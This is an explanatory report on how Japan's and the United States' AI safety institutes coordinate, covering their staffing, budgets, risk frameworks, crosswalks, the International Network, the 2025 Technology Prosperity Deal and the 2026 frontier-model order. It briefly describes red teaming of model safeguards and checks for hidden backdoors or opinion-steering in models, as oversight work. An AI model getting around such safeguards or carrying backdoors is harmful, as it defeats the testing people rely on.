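# How Japan and the United States coordinate on AI safety institutes and AI governance

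## The two institutes and the two rulebooks

Japan and the United States each run a small government institute that tests advanced artificial intelligence, and each publishes voluntary guidance on how companies should manage AI risk. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) opened the same month and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the American guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), and two Japanese ministries jointly issue the AI Guidelines for Business. Since 2024, officials from both countries have compared the two documents term by term and taken part in common testing exercises. In October 2025 the two governments signed a non-binding memorandum on science and technology.

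An AI safety institute mostly tests AI models and uses the results to write guidance for companies that have no testing staff of their own. Its staff give a model questions and tasks to see whether it can, for example, find and exploit a software flaw. They also attack the model's safeguards to see whether a determined user could get around them, which is known as red teaming. J-AISI's best-known publications are a guide to what evaluators should look for and a guide to red teaming. The institutes also compare methods with one another, since the same few models are sold nearly everywhere.

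Unless a legislature gives it the power, an institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model before release or share internal test results, and it cannot delay a launch or fine a company whose model does badly. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes that J-AISI is not a regulator and issues neither fines nor approvals. Anyone can test a finished product by paying for it, but testing an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, normally takes the developer's consent. When Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for a stronger J-AISI in December 2025, it wanted the world's developers to commission the institute to evaluate their models before release, but its proposal contained no power to compel them.

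### Japan's institute

J-AISI calls itself a virtual organisation, and its secretariat sits inside the IPA, a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. J-AISI (2026) translates the IPA's name as Innovation Platform Agency in its July overview, while older documents use Information-technology Promotion Agency.

Twelve ministries and agencies, including the foreign and defence ministries and the National Police Agency, take part in the institute's work. A council under the Cabinet Office settles government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee then decides on projects. The committee's chair is J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, who is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. The institute has partnership agreements with the IPA itself, the research institute RIKEN, and the national institutes for informatics,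 communications technology and industrial science. In its annual report, the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI concedes that the member organisations' different information rules and the layers of governance make it difficult to respond quickly.

J-AISI is also small. It had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also held posts elsewhere, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute (Cabinet Office, 2026). Under the plan, the institute would have 60 staff within the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by fiscal 2028. The Cabinet Office was also asking ministries to lend it 13 officials by about July. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, comparable to Britain's institute.

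J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million for the institute from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. It set aside the larger sum for evaluation tools, a dedicated test bed, computing and research contracts. Supplementary budgets are one-off, though, and the officials who drafted the plan were still looking for stable funding.

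In the same document, the Cabinet Office judged that in early 2026 J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, and relied on the work of others. The National Institute of Informatics made data for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which J-AISI then gave to other countries under its own name. NEC, an electronics company, and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, which J-AISI also published. Nobody at the institute was examining models for hidden backdoors or deliberate attempts to steer users' opinions.

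J-AISI's annual report gives a rather different account, presenting the open-source evaluation tool of September 2025 as one of the year's achievements. The two accounts are compatible, since the tool exists and companies can use it, but publishing a tool that a contractor built falls short of testing an unreleased model in-house. The Cabinet Office blamed thin staffing and budgets, as did METI (2026) in its plan for expanding the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*. After the ¥8.8 billion, hiring is probably a harder problem than funding. J-AISI cites a national shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil-service pay, and the ruling party wanted the institute to be free to pay above the government scale.

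### The US institute

CAISI's formal position is simpler. It is part of NIST, a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce that has no regulatory powers, so CAISI, like J-AISI, cannot block a model. Unlike J-AISI, it has had a working arrangement with the most important AI companies since its first year. According to the Cabinet Office's comparison, it has agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. NIST also brought more than 200 companies and other organisations into a research consortium around the institute.

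Available figures put the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) between about 30 and 60. A June overview, J-AISI (2025), gave about 30 staff and a plan for 80. The Cabinet Office was still using those numbers in April 2026, with a note that they dated from 2024. J-AISI's annual report of March 2026 gives about 60. For comparison, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026), published in September by the Korean business daily Edaily, put American AI safety evaluation staff at 34. That figure may cover only people who do technical evaluation, but the article's figure for Britain, 200, matches the British institute's whole headcount.

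The sources agree more closely on funding. The Cabinet Office lists $10 million for fiscal 2024, and Mint's *AI oversight* uses the same annual figure, compared with about £66 million for the British institute.

| | J-AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | February 2024, as US AISI |
| Host body | IPA, under METI and the Digital Agency | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Staff | 31 (April 2026); 60 planned, then 100 | About 60 (J-AISI, March 2026); 34 evaluation staff (Edaily, September 2026) |
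| Money | ¥380 million (FY2024) and ¥8.8 billion (FY2025), both supplementary budgets | About $10 million a year |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

Japan's supplementary budget for one year was nearly six times the American institute's annual figure of $10 million, which is about ¥1.5 billion at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used. The comparison overstates Japan's advantage, because a one-off sum for equipment and contracts does not buy experienced evaluators. Still, it suggests that the gap between the two institutes has less to do with money than with staff and access to developers, most of whom are American.

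### The two rulebooks

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023, before either institute existed. It applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts discharge letters. It *governs* the tool by deciding who answers for it and what staff may use it for. It *maps* the risk by recording what the letters are for, who relies on them and what happens if a drug dose is wrong. It *measures* the risk by checking a sample of letters against patient records and counting the errors. It then *manages* what it found, perhaps by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the tool, and monitors the tool if it stays in use. NIST treats governing as running through the other three functions. Each function has categories and subcategories, and an organisation picks the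 ones that fit its case.

METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, merging several older guidelines into version 1.0. The latest version, 1.2, dates from March 2026. J-AISI and METI jointly run the study group that updates the guidelines.

NIST organizes its framework by activity, while the Japanese ministries organized theirs by role, with duties that differ for AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. In the hospital's case, the laboratory that trained the underlying model is the developer, the software firm that built the letter-writing product on top of it is the provider, and the hospital is the user. One company can hold more than one role. For example, the guidelines call for developers to verify that their training data contain no personal data, confidential information or material that infringes copyright,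 which a hospital buying a finished product could hardly check.

Both documents are voluntary, but companies must still follow privacy, copyright and product-safety law, and a customer can write either document into a contract. Because a firm active in both countries may have to follow both documents, the governments published two crosswalks in 2024, which are tables that match the terms and requirements of one framework to those of the other. J-AISI also translated the AI RMF into Japanese. In addition to the guidelines, Japan has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act, which had no penalties when it began.

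### Frontier models, and where Japan gets them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary today, so lawmakers who need a fixed line often use the amount of computation that went into training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training a frontier model takes more capital than Japanese firms have had. *AISIへの期待*, a set of Cabinet Office slides (齊藤, 2026), puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109.08 billion in the United States, $9.29 billion in China and $0.93 billion in Japan. Japan's government and companies therefore rely mostly on American developers for the most capable models. The Cabinet Office named OpenAI and Anthropic as the AI developers it wanted in a joint response to serious incidents.

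The government is uneasy about this dependence. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) aims to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and applies that aim to GENAI, the AI service the government has opened to some 180,000 public employees. The government brought the plan's revision forward after rapid advances that included Anthropic's Claude Mythos, an American model, according to *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*, a Jiji Press report in Nation Thailand. In June 2026, METI also promised ¥387.3 billion for a domestic foundation model to control robots, according to *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026), a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News. That money goes to robotics, where Japanese industry is already strong, so it is unlikely to produce a replacement for American general-purpose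 models soon. J-AISI will continue to depend on companies that answer first to the US government for the models that worry governments most.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

Most of the dates up to 2025 come from an August overview by J-AISI (2025), and most of the later ones come from its annual report and the Cabinet Office's plans.

- January 2023: NIST publishes version 1.0 of the AI RMF.
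- May 2023: Japan, as G7 president, launches the Hiroshima Process, which goes on to produce principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit and opens its own institute.
- December 2023: The G7 agrees the Hiroshima Process policy framework; Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announces J-AISI.
- February 2024: US AISI and J-AISI open.
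- 19 April 2024: Japan issues version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business.
- 30 April 2024: The two sides publish the first crosswalk between the AI RMF and the guidelines.
- 18 September 2024: The second crosswalk follows.
- November 2024: The International Network, a group of government AI institutes that includes both countries, holds its first meeting in San Francisco.
- 28 March 2025: Japan updates the AI Guidelines for Business to version 1.1.
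- May 2025: Japan's parliament passes the AI Promotion Act.
- June 2025: US AISI becomes CAISI.
- 1 September 2025: The AI Promotion Act comes fully into force.
- 28 October 2025: Japan and the United States sign the Technology Prosperity Deal, the non-binding memorandum on science and technology.
- 29 October 2025: J-AISI signs a memorandum of cooperation, a statement of intent normally without legal force, with Anthropic.
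- December 2025: The International Network changes its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- 23 December 2025: Japan's cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan.
- March 2026: Japan issues version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business.
- 7 April 2026: The Cabinet Office sets out its plan to expand J-AISI to 60 and then 100 staff.
- 14 July 2026: The cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan, with a commitment to keep the AI Promotion Act under review.
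- November 2026: The government moves to amend the AI Promotion Act, with duties and penalties for advanced AI.
- 25 November 2026: Nippon.com publishes *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), on the government's latest statement of ambition.
- Early December 2026: The amendment is still a plan, and the AI Promotion Act applies without penalties.

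## How the institutes began working together, 2023–2024

Japan's work on AI testing grew out of diplomacy. At the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the talks on generative AI that became the Hiroshima Process. The G7 had agreed the principles and the code of conduct by October, and its digital ministers approved the wider policy framework on 1 December. These agreements covered what companies should do, but the G7 did not create a body that could test whether a model was safe.

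The British government had meanwhile put that idea at the centre of its own summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Kishida joined online on the second day, according to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Around the time of the summit, the British and American governments each announced an institute that would, according to TIME, give them the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models. Britain converted its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had answered directly to the prime minister, into its institute. The US government placed its institute in NIST, just after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered safety guidelines, hiring, research and the government's own use of the technology.

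### Japan's decision to open an institute

Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party reacted within six weeks. On 14 December its digital policy group published an urgent proposal on AI safety, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). The party praised the government's speed on the Hiroshima Process but warned that the rest of the world was already looking beyond rule-making. It cited as evidence the Bletchley summit, the two new institutes, Biden's order, and guidelines on secure AI development from government agencies in 18 countries.

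Kishida announced a Japanese institute a week later, on 21 December, at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he noted that Britain and the United States had created bodies for AI safety research and said Japan needed an organisation to study evaluation methods and draw up standards in cooperation with them. He wanted it open by about January. He did not say that it would test models. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* listed other functions the government had in mind, including helping with software for assessing AI risks and serving as an accreditation body for AI companies.

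J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024, a few weeks late, as the third AI safety institute after the British and American ones. Ten ministries and agencies took part at the start, two fewer than today. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) no longer included accreditation among the institute's tasks and listed three provisional ones: researching criteria and standards for safety evaluation, studying how to carry out evaluations, and working with counterparts abroad, including the American and British institutes.

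Two weeks later, on 29 February, METI and nine other ministries and agencies attended the first inter-ministry meeting on J-AISI. According to the minutes, the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, planned to use its foreign ties to learn from the countries that were ahead and then put Japan in a position to lead. She also hoped to help Japan's AI industry compete abroad and to let people in Japan use the world's most advanced technology with confidence. Sanae Takaichi, then the science and technology minister and later prime minister, asked the ministries for staff.

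### What the two governments promised each other

US and Japanese officials began work on the crosswalk between the NIST AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business in January 2024, before J-AISI existed and while the Japanese guidelines were still a draft. On 6 and 7 February, a week before J-AISI opened, the two governments held their regular dialogue on digital policy, which mostly concerns telecommunications and data. In the *Joint Statement from the 14th U.S.-Japan Dialogue on Digital Economy* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024), published on 27 February, they promised to promote cooperation between the new institutes to encourage interoperability in AI governance. Interoperability here means that a company following one country's guidance can show how far it already meets the other's. The State Department led the American delegation, and the list of participating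 US agencies does not include NIST, which would have to carry out the pledge on the US side.

During Kishida's official visit to Washington on 10 April 2024, he and Biden committed to the Hiroshima Process and to "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes" in the *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They did not explain what the collaboration would involve.

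The details are in a document that the two governments coordinated and released the same day, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024). It contains four commitments that bear on the institutes:

- The two countries planned to support each other in establishing their institutes, although both institutes had by then opened.
- They committed to future collaboration, including on "interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations for AI safety".
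- They reported that the crosswalk was under way and described its purpose as interoperability between their policy frameworks.
- They pledged to cooperate on the risks of synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered. Each would label official government content where possible, and both would work on detection, research and standards.

The governments called the fact sheet an overview of "political understandings" and plans, so neither side took on a legal duty. They set no deadline or budget for the work on AI safety, and the only specific product they named was the crosswalk. The United States had agreed to more with Britain nine days earlier. Under a memorandum of 1 April, the American and British institutes would run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and exchange staff, according to CryptoSlate's *US, UK enter agreement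 to develop AI safety standards*. The Japanese text includes neither a joint test nor a staff exchange, most likely because J-AISI was two months old and had no testers to exchange.

### What followed from the April statement

The two crosswalks are the clearest results. J-AISI published the first one twenty days after the leaders met and the second in September. *AI safety initiative in Japan* (Hiramoto, 2024), a set of slides by J-AISI's secretary general, labels the first "terminology" and the second "contents". The leaders' statement gave this technical exercise political backing, but their officials had already been working on it for three months.

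J-AISI's Japanese translation of the AI RMF, published on 4 July with NIST's accompanying playbook, is less closely connected to what the leaders had said, since they had not mentioned a translation. The *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) explains that J-AISI had the US Departments of Commerce and State check the text so that both countries would share a fixed interpretation. The work was modest, but a Japanese compliance officer and an American auditor who disagree about a term in the framework can now consult a Japanese wording that both governments have seen.

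J-AISI's two September 2024 guides, on evaluating AI systems and on red teaming, are Japanese documents built on the Japanese guidelines. They also drew on the crosswalk, so American concepts reached them indirectly. In May 2024 J-AISI published a survey of recent American AI policy that concentrated on NIST, and it later added one on AI and elections in the United States.

Contact between the institutes consisted mostly of meetings. J-AISI joined the directors of the American and British institutes on a panel at Stanford on 16 April, held talks with the Americans and others at the Seoul summit in May, and shared another panel with the US director on 31 May. J-AISI (2025) lists these in its January overview, alongside conferences and discussions with other governments, but it lists no model test that the Japanese and American institutes ran as a pair. By this account, the April 2024 pledge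 led to no bilateral evaluations that year. The two institutes did their joint testing as part of a larger group.

### The International Network

The network of AI safety institutes dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of institutes to put it into practice. Kishida took part by video. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, summarises his message. It was largely about the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started, including the group of supporting countries he had launched at the OECD earlier that month.

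The network's membership changed between Seoul and the first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and looked like potential members, as the think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but they took part only through the European Union. Kenya joined although it had not signed. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had attended Bletchley but was not a member, as Silicon UK noted in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

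Despite the Network's name, only some members had a working institute. Others sent an existing office with a government mandate, and Canada and South Korea opened their institutes only in November 2024. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a commentary written before the meeting by the American think tank IAPS, found that many fundamental aspects of the Network were still undecided, including joint funding and its relationship to other international forums.

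The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. (J-AISI's overviews mistakenly give 10 and 11 November.) In a mission statement adopted on the second day, the members described themselves as technical organisations and affirmed the Seoul Statement as the basis of their work (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The meeting covered the risks of synthetic content, tests of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run), and risk assessment for advanced AI systems. The members also presented the results of a first joint test, and funders committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, according to the trade press article *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

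The United States became the Network's first chair, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from the American standards body ANSI. By mid-2025 J-AISI was listing Britain as the secretariat. Japan had a narrower role, co-chairing with Singapore the session on evaluating models in several languages. The topic suited Japan because safeguards checked mainly in English may work less reliably in Japanese, and a Japanese institute has a reason to look for this difference that an American one lacks.

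### What each side wanted

Kishida and his party wanted Japan to keep its place in a debate that was moving from principles to testing, and Murakami wanted access to institutes with more expertise. The government also wanted the Hiroshima Process to spread beyond the G7, and in the February 2024 statement Japan and the United States agreed to recruit support for its code of conduct.

American aims are harder to establish because the US position in these documents appears mostly in joint texts. The Biden administration seems to have wanted a US-led group of technical bodies, since Raimondo launched the Network, her department co-hosted it and the US took the chair. The crosswalk also benefited NIST. Other countries' guidelines and international standards had already been matched to the AI RMF, and each new match made the American framework more useful as a common reference.

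The two governments conceived of their AI safety institutes somewhat differently. In slides of March 2024, Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) compared the institutes and described the American one as concerned with AI that posed serious risks to national security, economic security, or health and safety. NIST would prepare guidelines and tools, and developers would use them and report the results to the government, a duty imposed by Biden's order rather than by the institute. The Cabinet Office provisionally gave J-AISI a wider scope, not limited to generative AI or large general-purpose models, but a lighter task, studying standards and methods. J-AISI's January 2025 overview specifies that the institute is not a research and development organisation.

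J-AISI and US AISI differed in their mandates and their access to developers. J-AISI had no counterpart to US AISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2024 the two institutes could not swap results on unreleased models. Size does not explain the difference, since J-AISI, counting part-timers, was about as large as US AISI at the start of 2025.

### Promises and results at the end of 2024

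| Promise | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| A Japanese institute by about January 2024 | Opened on 14 February 2024 |
| Accreditation of AI companies, in early reports of J-AISI's functions | No scheme; J-AISI was studying certification |
| A crosswalk between the two rulebooks | Published in two parts, in April and September |
| Interoperable standards, methods and evaluations | Shared terms and a checked translation; no test by the two institutes alone |
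| US–Japan cooperation on synthetic content | One of the Network's three subjects, with new research money |
| An international network of institutes | Ten members, a mission statement and one joint test |
| A common approach to assessing the risks of advanced AI | A joint statement of key points; detailed methods still to come |

The last row mattered most for frontier models and was the least finished. J-AISI planned to work with the other institutes to turn the joint statement into specific actions and evaluation methods. It also expected the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 to strongly influence whether the Network kept its existing subjects or took up new ones.

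## What changed after the United States turned from safety to standards

In January 2025, the month before governments met in Paris, the new US president, Donald Trump, signed an order reversing Joe Biden's AI policies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) lists the reversal among its AI measures. Biden's order of October 2023 had required developers to report safety test results to the government, and that requirement ended with it. US AISI remained in place, and its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on Biden's order.

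The institute kept its old name for another five months. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science." Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to CIO Dive. He also promised that the department would look for vulnerabilities and threats in U.S. and foreign AI systems, which is roughly what the institute had been doing.

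Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in a commentary listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because the new centre would uphold national security standards that were not supposed to limit anyone. He thought the commitment to standards had survived but the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the announcement as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

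### What CAISI is for

NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would remain inside NIST and act as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The same sentence opens the institute's current web page, with "SI", for super intelligence, where "AI" used to be. In autumn 2026 the institute changed its name again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, although its agreement with Japan uses the name CAISI. The page sets out six tasks:

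- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
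- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on evaluation;
- represent American interests abroad.

Most of these tasks would have suited the old institute, which already tested models for serious risks to national security. CAISI's mandate puts more emphasis on rival countries, and its evaluations of Chinese models follow from that. The biggest difference for a foreign partner is the last task, which directs CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work for US dominance of international standards. J-AISI has no comparable instruction. Japanese officials who discuss a common test method with CAISI are now dealing with a measurement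 body that also has a trade mandate, and Japan is planning to regulate the developers CAISI is supposed to protect.

The administration extended the same approach to diplomacy. In July 2025 it published America's AI Action Plan, which contains nearly a hundred federal actions and has international diplomacy and security as one of its themes. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in Japan that October, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and added that Washington wanted bilateral agreements as the foundation. Japan had spent two years building the multilateral Hiroshima Process, so its government had to reconcile that work with Washington's preference for bilateral deals.

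The United States nevertheless stayed in the International Network. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" and "institutes", the two words the American body had removed from its own name six months earlier. The new name is closer to NIST's vocabulary than to that of the Seoul Statement, which was about the science of AI safety. The members kept publishing, and NIST announced a list of practices and open questions on measurement published under the new name.

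### The partial return to security testing in 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, almost exactly a year after Lutnick's announcement. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending government networks against cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. One section sets up a voluntary procedure for developers of frontier models.

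The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it crosses the threshold, after consulting other officials. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The partners get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Trump also ruled out reading this section as authorising a compulsory licence or pre-release approval.

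The order was a compromise. The White House almost issued a version in May but withdrew it over fears that it would hold back American AI, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Slaughter and May's interview with American lawyers. The final text cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. The lawyers still considered the order a marked departure from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, although several states have passed AI laws of their own.

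Executive Order 14409 does not assign CAISI any task by name. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work on frontier models, and they must consult the Department of Commerce through the director of NIST. CAISI has some part in testing models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), but outsiders cannot tell how large that part is. On 3 August, the White House said the voluntary AI testing framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

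This creates a practical problem for J-AISI because its American counterpart leads unclassified evaluations, while the tests that decide whether a model is dangerous enough for special handling are classified and belong to an intelligence agency. Japan could ask to be a trusted partner, since the order does not limit that status to Americans, but it has no right to it. Its government also has reason to doubt that it would be among the first accepted, because in June 2026 some US restrictions on Anthropic's newest models still applied to organisations outside the United States when American ones had regained access.

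On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes NASA officials hurrying to comply. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the new term for now covers exactly the technologies that the law already defined as AI. CAISI's second new name is therefore not evidence that its mission has changed, unlike the first, which came with a policy statement.

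The centre's management has changed more than its mandate. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, described a centre without a permanent leader. The department hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. CNA, relying on The Information, reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, and that three of its senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. Some critics feared that the administration would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

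AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared. By mid-November NIST did list a paper on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation, issued under the centre's latest name. Still, J-AISI cannot easily plan joint work with a body whose leaders keep changing and whose publication policy is unclear.

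### What the Technology Prosperity Deal contains

Japan and the United States had rewritten the terms of their cooperation before most of this happened. Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Kratsios signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The deal, formally the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, begins with AI and also covers quantum computing, biotechnology, telecommunications, fusion and space. Four of the AI section's eight areas of focus bear on governance.

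The most specific clause covers the institutes. The two governments intend to work on "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between J-AISI and CAISI towards a shared mission of promoting AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem. They list three kinds of work: best practices in AI metrology, the development of industry standards, and, to support continued adoption of AI, a better understanding of advanced models and sector-specific applications.

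Metrology, the science of measurement, deals in AI with questions such as how much a model's score varies between runs of the same test, and whether two laboratories testing the same model would get the same result. NIST AI 800-3, for example, argues that evaluations become more statistically sound when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse the results. The Japanese and American institutes could not rely on each other's findings without this kind of work. If J-AISI reported that a model refused 90% of dangerous requests in Japanese and CAISI found 95% in English, nobody could tell whether the safeguards were weaker in Japanese until both institutes knew how much their own figures varied by chance.

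The only phrase that could cover joint tests of frontier models is the one about understanding advanced models. It is broad enough to allow them, but the AI part of the deal doesn't mention "evaluation" or "risk", and "safety" appears only in J-AISI's name. The White House narrowed the clause a little further when it presented the deal to Americans in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), which mentions that the deal will "refocus" the partnership but leaves out "advancing". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, described the new focus as metrology and standards innovation.

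In a separate clause, each side agrees to promote mutual understanding of the other's guidelines and frameworks, with the goal of "harmonizing practices as applicable" so that they become interoperable. In one respect this is more ambitious than the 2024 crosswalks, which left both documents unchanged, because harmonising practices would require companies or officials in the two countries to start doing some things in the same way. But the clause provides only for promoting understanding, and "as applicable" lets either government decide that a practice does not apply to it.

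The clause on pro-innovation policy frameworks concerns industrial strategy. The two governments want policies that help other users adopt an AI ecosystem led by Japan and the United States. They do not define "pro-innovation", but the AI Promotion Act plainly qualifies because it has no penalties. It is uncertain whether Washington will think the same of a law with duties and penalties for advanced AI. An American negotiator could cite the clause against the planned amendment, but Japan would not break a legal commitment by passing it.

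Finally, the two sides intend to enforce existing "protection measures" rigorously, strengthen the measures for critical and sensitive technologies, and make the AI supply chain more resilient. They do not specify the measures, but they most likely mean export controls on chips and other technology, which trade officials handle without J-AISI. The clause matters to AI governance because it shows that the risk the two governments were most willing to put in writing in 2025 was losing technology to a rival country.

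Compared with the commitments that President Biden and Prime Minister Kishida made in Washington, some subjects survived in a different form and others disappeared.

| Subject | April 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The institutes | Collaboration on interoperable standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety | A partnership "refocused" on innovation, measurement and industry standards |
| The rulebooks | A crosswalk between the two frameworks | Mutual understanding, with harmonised practices "as applicable" |
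| AI-generated content | Labelling, detection, research and standards | No commitment |
| Hiroshima Process | A joint commitment by the two leaders | No mention |
| Advanced models | Evaluations for AI safety | Better understanding of the models, to drive adoption |

### A deal without duties or money

The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations under Japanese, American or international law. It commits neither government to spend money and does not change existing agreements between them. Either side can end it by written notice, and the cooperation would then stop on an agreed date or, if they could not agree on one, 180 days after the notice. A government that lost interest could also let the work lapse without giving notice, because doing so would break no obligation.

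Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who used to work on international science policy at the White House and the State Department, told McKenzie that the deal resembled the non-binding statements on quantum research that earlier administrations had signed. He thought it could lead to significant collaboration if both sides supported it. But new projects might have to go through the full proposal and review process in each country, he said, so results could take years. Few people would therefore have expected much by the end of 2026, so the lack of results so far is weaker evidence of failure than it first appears.

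McKenzie also reported two less encouraging facts. The formal science and technology agreement between Japan and the United States, which is separate from the deal, was nearing the end of its latest 18-month extension, made in July 2024. Donovan read the new deal as a sign that the two countries would extend the agreement again. The State Department had also abolished the office that negotiated and oversaw thousands of international science agreements. The department had led the American delegation when the two governments first promised cooperation between their institutes in February 2024.

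The choice of signatories may help J-AISI a little. The Cabinet Office, which signed for Japan, houses the council that decides J-AISI's policy. Kratsios signed for the United States. His office had no authority over NIST in 2025, but he has apparently been helping to manage CAISI since about April 2026, so he is now in a position to have the promise carried out.

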